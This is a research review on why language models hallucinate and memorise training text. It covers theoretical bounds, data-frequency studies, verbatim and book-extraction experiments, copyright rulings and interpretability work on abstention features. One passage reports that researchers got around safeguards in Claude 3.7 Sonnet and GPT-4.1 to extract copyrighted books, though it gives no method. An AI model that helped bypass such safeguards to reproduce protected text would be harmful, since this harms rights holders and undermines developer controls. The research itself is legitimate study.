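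They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies that each gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when it was lower.

To test the role of calibration, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about them. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% even though the singleton rate of the original data stayed the same, as the theory allows. The model also stopped improving at recalling facts on request, while one trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repeating examples early reduced it,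 but only by 8–10%.

These results support the link between singletons and fabrication, but they do not show how strong that link is in a large model. Miao and Kearns report that its strength varied considerably with the model and the data, and they did not measure the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus. The test was also not fully independent of the theory, since Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

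### Is fabrication inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a much stronger conclusion through a separate argument from the theory of computation. It defines hallucination for a simplified world in which every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s). In that world, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

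Xu and colleagues' proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models of a given type, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. They extend this to infinitely many inputs by making the correct answer to each sₙ differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ through hₙ.

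The theorem applies to any computable model, whatever its architecture or training data. But its proof starts from the models' outputs and defines the correct answers to contradict them. Ordinary facts, such as the capital of France, are not defined this way, and the proof does not show that the questions people ask resemble the ones it constructs. Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems, such as writing out every string of length n from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. This limit is real, but it does little to explain why models invent facts such as birthdays.

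The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. A model that failed on every question more than a million pages long would be wrong about infinitely many inputs, but no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors are unavoidable but argues that they can be made very rare. According to its subtitle, this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems that models have in practice.

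Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a model does not have to answer every question. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it responds to everything else with "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their own result as a proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

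Much of this dispute is about what counts as an error. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is wrong unless it is the one correct output, whereas Kalai and colleagues always treat an abstention as valid. Xu and colleagues concede elsewhere in their paper that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from a database or other tools.

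*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the stronger claim using the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. The paper concludes that any language model must get infinitely many cases wrong, but its proof allows the model to answer only 0 or 1. The conclusion does not follow if the model can also answer "I don't know". A system could run each program for one minute, answer "yes" if it finishes and "I don't know" otherwise, and never make a false statement.

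A system can avoid fabricating by abstaining, so fabrication is not inevitable for every possible system. But the question-and-answer database avoids errors by refusing almost everything, so it does not show that a broadly useful assistant can avoid fabrication. The main bound does not settle whether one can. It applies to any model, but δ may be large after post-training, and the guaranteed minimum can then fall to zero. A deployed assistant may still fabricate for other reasons, including tests that give no credit for abstaining.

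### Truth and variety

A system that has to produce new statements faces a tradeoff even when it has no difficult questions to answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this tradeoff as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary secretly chooses a "language" (here, an infinite set of strings) from a list that the algorithm knows, then reveals the strings in that set one by one. After each, the algorithm must produce a new string without being told whether it belongs to the set. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces is new and belongs to the set.

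Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that an algorithm can always produce valid new strings if the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An algorithm can therefore learn to produce valid strings without ever learning exactly which strings the language contains.

The algorithm does this by choosing cautiously. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8, and the adversary has revealed 8, 16 and 24, which fit all four. The number 32 is also in all four sets, but 10 is only in the first two. The algorithm is therefore safer choosing from the multiples of 8, the narrowest set that fits, and widening its choice if a number such as 12 rules that set out.

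Enough examples will identify the right one of four candidates, but in an infinite list there may always be a narrower candidate that still fits. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the chain. Once the true language is in the chain, every later candidate lies inside it, so all their strings are valid. But the algorithm may use a smaller and smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid both.

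*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, cannot meet two requirements at once. The generator learns from random samples of the true language. As the number of samples grows, the chance that it can produce anything invalid must fall to zero, and the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string must rise to one. A model that only writes "I am a language model" meets the first requirement but not the second.

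This result makes the connection between fabricated and derivative output more precise, since a model can avoid invalid statements by producing only a narrow range of safe ones. But the requirements are far stricter than a user needs. A model fails if it could produce even one false sentence, however improbable, or if there is even one true sentence it could never produce. The theorem also concerns training data that grows without limit, so it does not give an error rate for any actual model. Later work measures breadth by degree. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) describes definitions by Kleinberg and Wei that use the density of an algorithm's output within the true language.

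The impossibility also depends on the algorithm receiving only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that an algorithm also given examples of invalid strings, labelled as such, can achieve validity and full breadth for any list of languages that can be numbered. Pretraining provides no such labels, but post-training can mark which of a model's answers were wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that such feedback could be crucial for reducing hallucination without making the output too narrow. But their proof assumes correct labels, and preference data can favour a false answer or penalise an admission of ignorance, as in Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

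## How do the amount and repetition of training data matter?

The singleton bound deals with facts that appear exactly once in the training text, but most facts that people ask about appear more often, some of them millions of times. Frequency also helps explain two of the three failures, because models tend to invent answers about facts that are rare in the training text and to copy passages that appear in it often. However, work from 2026 suggests that large models have stored many of the rare facts they get wrong, and whether a model copies a passage also depends on the model's size and on the prompt.

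### Rare facts

The best-known evidence on facts is from 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a large set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

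The counts are rough because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

Two results from Kandpal and colleagues are good evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy, and that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. First, people who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. Second, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had already answered badly.

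Kandpal and colleagues doubted that scale would fix the problem. They argued that collecting more web text would not help much because different collections cover the same subjects in much the same proportions. They also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. That estimate extends a trend line to a model almost six million times larger than any they tested, and it now looks much too high. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of AA-Omniscience's deliberately difficult questions, although these differ from the questions Kandpal and colleagues used.

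More recent work puts model size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software then compared each reference with scholarly databases and scored it from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its title, authors, year and other details. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

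quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores, and 74–94% within a single family of models.

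In the steep middle part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08. By these figures, a model ten times larger could score the same on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications.

Smith and colleagues suggest an explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The representations overlap, so recalling one concept brings interference from others. Seeing a concept more often strengthens its signal, and a larger network has less interference. The model recalls a fact when the signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference. The researchers say their data fit this account but do not rule out others.

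The smallest models filled in a citation template with details that matched no real work, rather than garbling real references. This helps explain fabricated citations, which the singleton theorem accounts for poorly because most papers' titles appear several times in the training text. A small model may still fail to recall these titles because their signal is too weak.

The study has two weaknesses. The models chose which references to list, and may have raised their scores by listing the ones they recalled best. The number of publications also measures two things at once, because a popular topic's facts are repeated more often, but there are also more of them to remember.

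### Stored but out of reach

A model could get a rare fact wrong because it doesn't know the fact or, as in Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, because it fails to use what it knows. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the missing name, date or place. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two of these reversed the order in which the text presented the fact. If an article said that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reversed question would ask which band played its first gig there.

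GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure but could not recall 25–33% of them without extended reasoning. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they failed to recall directly.

The earlier finding that models make more errors on rare facts still holds, but these results suggest that in the largest models the main reason may be that rare facts are harder to retrieve. The results on reversed questions also support this explanation. Models answered these less well than direct questions, but did no worse on them when they only had to pick the right answer from a list.

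However, the size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two versions of the storage test, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. A model equally good at all six tasks would therefore appear to have a recall problem. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, whereas a birthday that appears only in one local obituary may well be missing from the weights altogether, so the singleton bound still applies to facts of that kind.

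### How much fits in the weights

However often facts appear, a model has limited room for them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is

memorised bits = H(x) − H(x | model)

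where H(x) is the length of the shortest description of the data, and H(x | model) is the length of the shortest description for someone who also has the model. If the model gives a string a high probability, its description can be very short. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

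Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model must lose most of the detail in its training text.

The exact limit is uncertain. The models in the capacity measurements had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the result to a large model is a big extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated a version of the random-data experiment on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The limit also depends on the shape of the network. *How Much Information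 Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found in experiments that the number of facts a model could memorise grew roughly with the logarithm of its number of layers, so each extra layer added less than the one before.

More parameters therefore give a model more room for facts. More data introduces facts that the model could not otherwise have learned, but it also spreads the same capacity over more items. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual examples until they ran out of capacity. With still more data, the models memorised less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

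Repeating a fact in the training data makes a model more likely to use some of its capacity to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. However, *FictionalQA* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, notes that too much repetition can make a model worse overall.

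### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Developers could try to fill the gaps by fine-tuning a finished model on facts it lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what this does to the facts the model already had. They first asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

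The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the fine-tuning data. By then, its accuracy on the test questions was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. The relationship was close to a straight line:

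accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Learning a fine-tuning set made up entirely of facts the model already knew would give a predicted accuracy of 44.2%, compared with 28.6% for a set made up entirely of facts it didn't know. Longer training on unknown facts also reduced the model's recall of the facts it knew best. After training only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about those best-known facts if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after the full 50 passes.

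Repetition can therefore teach a model a rare fact while weakening its knowledge of common ones. Fine-tuning might teach the model a habit of stating things it has no basis for, since it rewards the model for doing so. The new facts might instead interfere with similar facts the model had already learned.

An experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports interference as the explanation. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause such mistakes, even when the model learned many new facts of this kind. A general habit of making things up should have caused mistakes in both cases. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect: after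 a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Controlled studies reviewed in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found the same harm beyond short trivia answers, in longer texts and in ordinary instruction data, where a single answer may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. The harm is partly avoidable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a method that keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before fine-tuning, which allowed the model to learn new facts while preserving the old ones.

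### Memorised passages

Copying requires a model to store an exact sequence of words, which takes far more information than storing the gist of a fact. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if training on it made the model assign an unusually high probability to those exact words. Extraction means getting the model to output them, and a model can memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

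Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out the basic pattern using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things increased the chance of a match:

- **Repetition.** The share of passages that the model reproduced rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but it did happen.
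- **Model size.** A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% after seeing 450.

The researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages do not apply to the whole training set. They estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the full data. To check that the larger models were not just better at guessing, they also tested GPT-2, which had different training data, on the same passages. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

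Larger models and more repetition therefore reduce fabrication but increase copying. They make a model more likely to recall a fact that it might otherwise invent, and also to repeat word for word a paragraph that it might otherwise rephrase. The tradeoff is not exact, because a model can learn a fact from many differently worded documents without memorising any of them.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern. *FictionalQA* notes that larger models start to memorise after fewer repetitions. *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts generally increased memorisation in multilingual models too. Larger size increased memorisation in GPT-style models, but not consistently in an older design with separate networks for reading the input and writing the output.

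Counting only exact matches also misses much copying. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of continuing it correctly. They found that 1.42% of the passages were extractable when the continuation had to be exact, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

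### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and their developers do not publish the training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They used thirteen older books, eleven still under copyright in the United States, and one new novel as a control. To exclude chance resemblances, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

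They recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of these, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, are under copyright in the United States, while *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are not. For the Harry Potter book, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
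| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. They had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised. Most of the other tests with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered nothing from the control novel, which was published after the models' training data ended. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025.

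The results fit the idea that repetition leads to copying, since people widely quote and repost these famous books. But Ahmed and colleagues didn't test that idea. They chose mainly books that an open model had already memorised heavily, and nobody outside the companies can count how often each one appeared in training.

Some of the output was derivative without being a copy. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, the researchers found no passage long enough to count as extraction. But its version used different words to describe the same characters meeting the same pale figures in the same forest.

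### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, and any good model can finish a common phrase. A model can also add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that output alone does not prove memorisation.

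Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, agree that a match is not enough by itself, but they think the problem has a solution. They compare the model's performance on training text with its performance on similar text that it cannot have seen. In one test they gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from afterwards:

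| Length of the exact match | Training passages | Rate expected for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For matches of 10 tokens, the rate for unseen text is about a quarter of the rate for training text. A researcher who looked only at training text would count all 7.54% as memorisation. Matches of 50 tokens are rarer but are much stronger evidence of memorisation. The 0.04% comes from a single match, in a passage that turned out to include text the model had probably seen.

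The same comparison works with probabilities instead of exact matches. For each training passage, the researchers calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages and the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. With 5,000 unseen passages and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorised only if at most four unseen passages score as high. The method is only as good as the match between the two sets of text. If the unseen passages were harder to predict for some other reason, it would find too much memorisation.

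Cooper and colleagues then ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B using whole books, comparing each with a later book by the same author. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability p of appearing in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a passage counted as memorised if its probability was above about 10⁻²¹, roughly the highest probability of any new passage in the later book. The evidence of memorisation is weakest for passages just above this threshold, and producing one of them with 95% certainty would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Exact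 extraction would recover only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts.

The minimum match length used to count memorization can greatly change the result. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes another team's claim that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. The team counted any match of five or more consecutive words and pooled the matches from 100 attempts per excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could qualify, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which might have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the team's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real extraction.

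Cooper also co-wrote the two studies of open models above and the study of commercial chatbots, so much of the recent evidence comes from one overlapping group. The comparison with unseen text makes the group's results easier to check, at least for models with public training data.

### Copying in ordinary use

Extraction studies try to make models copy, so their rates are a poor guide to how much models copy when someone asks for a cover letter. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared chatbots' answers to ordinary requests with text on the public web. The answers routinely contained snippets that also appeared online. A few answers overlapped much more than the rest, and in the most extreme cases nearly all of an answer matched existing text, often pieced together from several sources.

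Some of these short matches will be idioms or standard phrases that a person might also write, rather than memorised passages. The companies also keep their training data private, so the snippets were matched against the web, which may include text the models were not trained on. Without a comparison like the one for Wikipedia passages, it is hard to say how many of the snippets are copies.

Long copies are probably much less common in ordinary use. Even when OLMo 2 32B received the exact beginning of a training passage, its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens in fewer than 1% of cases. Users seldom type the exact beginning of an existing document, although programmers are an exception because they often work with files containing existing code. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 report that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, rarely produced memorised code, and did so mostly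 after receiving long excerpts that closely resembled existing code. These findings don't establish a current rate for the leading chatbots.

### Memorisation in court

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in GEMA v OpenAI that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics and that reproducing them in its answers infringed copyright. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in Getty Images v Stability AI, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of the works it has memorised, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Two US courts ruled in 2025, in Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, that training a language model on copyrighted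 books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. But the judges in both cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Lemley, who has represented defendants in several of these cases, and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work from it. Under that test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that is realistically extractable would matter more than the 68.5% that the model has memorised.

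## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer?

Training data affects which facts a model can recall, but a model that can't recall a fact could still decline to answer. DeepSeek-V3 instead invented birthdays for Adam Kalai. Researchers measure the activity inside models, and sometimes change it, to find out what makes a model answer or decline.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which every layer of the network updates in turn. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for a concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activity, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong. Steering means adding a feature artificially while the model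 runs:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activity at one token, d is the direction of the feature and α is the strength of the push.

### Familiar names

The best-known account of fabrication comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They used the copy to trace which features activated or suppressed others, then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the original model.

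One example is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku did not recognise. When the model acted as a base model and continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable prediction because a sentence with this opening nearly always names a sport. But when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

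Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name switches them off. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball". The name Batkin does not set off this chain, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

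Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

A model can invent an answer when the name in a question is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed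 these features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

On this account, the signal that permits an answer depends on whether the model recognises the name, which is only a rough guide to whether it can recall the particular fact. This would also explain why invented answers are plausible, since the model's other associations with the name still shape them.

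But this evidence comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity, and some failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that the features they found are only part of the mechanism.

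### An "unknown entity" feature in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active almost only on one group. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

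Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, far more than usual. Changing the weights so that the model could not produce this feature greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

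The researchers had found these features in the base model, but they also changed the chat model's behaviour. Post-training therefore seems to have built refusals partly on a signal from pretraining. The "unknown" feature also weakened the link between the name and the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. Adding this feature may therefore make a model worse at recalling facts and more likely to decline to answer.

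### Does the model normally use this feature?

To get these results, Ferrando and colleagues added a push about twice as large as the activity already present. A push that large could affect behaviour through routes the model does not ordinarily use. Che and Li tested this possibility in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026).

Steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of declined questions about unknown names from 33% to 79% in the smaller Gemma model, confirming the original effect. But setting the feature to a value near the top of its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches, at the name's last token alone, raised the share by 12 points.

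They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma declined 27.7 points more of the unknown ones. The measure of interest is how much of this difference moves with the feature:

share transferred = change in the refusal rate after copying the value / normal difference in refusal rates

Copying the "unknown" feature's value into questions about known names transferred 12% of the difference, or about 3.4 points, and this result was not clearly different from zero. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model depends on the feature, since it shows how much of the difference disappears. Che and Li ran both tests on the published features and on broader directions, which they calculated by subtracting the average activity for known names from the average for unknown names:

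| Feature or direction | Share transferred to known names | Share removed from unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, published "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, published "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broader direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader direction | 89% | 7% |

In Llama, adding the broader direction was almost enough to produce the normal refusal rate, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a much larger effect than adding it.

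Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the more common name. Copying all of Gemma's activity at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered almost all of that gain. Copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it, so the useful information was present at that point in the network but was not in this feature.

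The steering experiment on Gemma therefore shows that researchers can control refusals with the "unknown" feature, but gives little reason to think that the model normally relies on it. The result doesn't directly refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in a different model. But they also used unusually strong interventions, so their account needs the same test within the normal range. Che and Li's broader directions suggest that familiarity does influence refusals, but through something more complex than a single feature.

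### Abstention that comes too late

Another approach is to look for the parts of the network that push a model toward answering or declining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They used three sets of questions, each with answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, or required multiple steps but were missing a supporting document.

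For each question, they compared two of the model's scores just before it produced its first token:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

Δ predicts whether the model will answer (zero or more) or abstain (negative). This prediction matched the full response in 97.6% of cases.

The margin Δ helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly picked unanswerable one, averaged 0.81. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect signal would give 1. But the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

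Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split Δ into contributions. They attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, or closed under pressure to open, made up the "commit-abstain circuit". In the median model, this circuit contained 5.2% of the components. Contributions towards answering built up through the first 80% of the network, even for unanswerable questions on which the model eventually abstained. Components favouring abstention mostly acted later. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, they acted too late and too weakly to bring Δ below +3.25, so the model answered.

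The models separated answerable from unanswerable questions imperfectly, so a stronger abstention signal alone would not have fixed their errors. Before any change, they wrongly answered 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declined 32% of the answerable ones. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers to 19.7% but raised wrongful refusals to 41.5%.

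The labels on the components are also easy to misread. Removing the components labelled as promoting answering made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and 3.4% changing the other way. The researchers had given this label to components that contribute more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them made the models worse at distinguishing the two.

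Nguyen and colleagues' account seems to reverse the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku declines by default unless familiarity overrides this, whereas in these ten models the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention corrects it. The models, methods and questions also differ. Recognising that a passage lacks the answer is a different task from recognising that the weights lack a fact. Nguyen and colleagues do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the invented Karpathy paper, so neither account is yet a general explanation.

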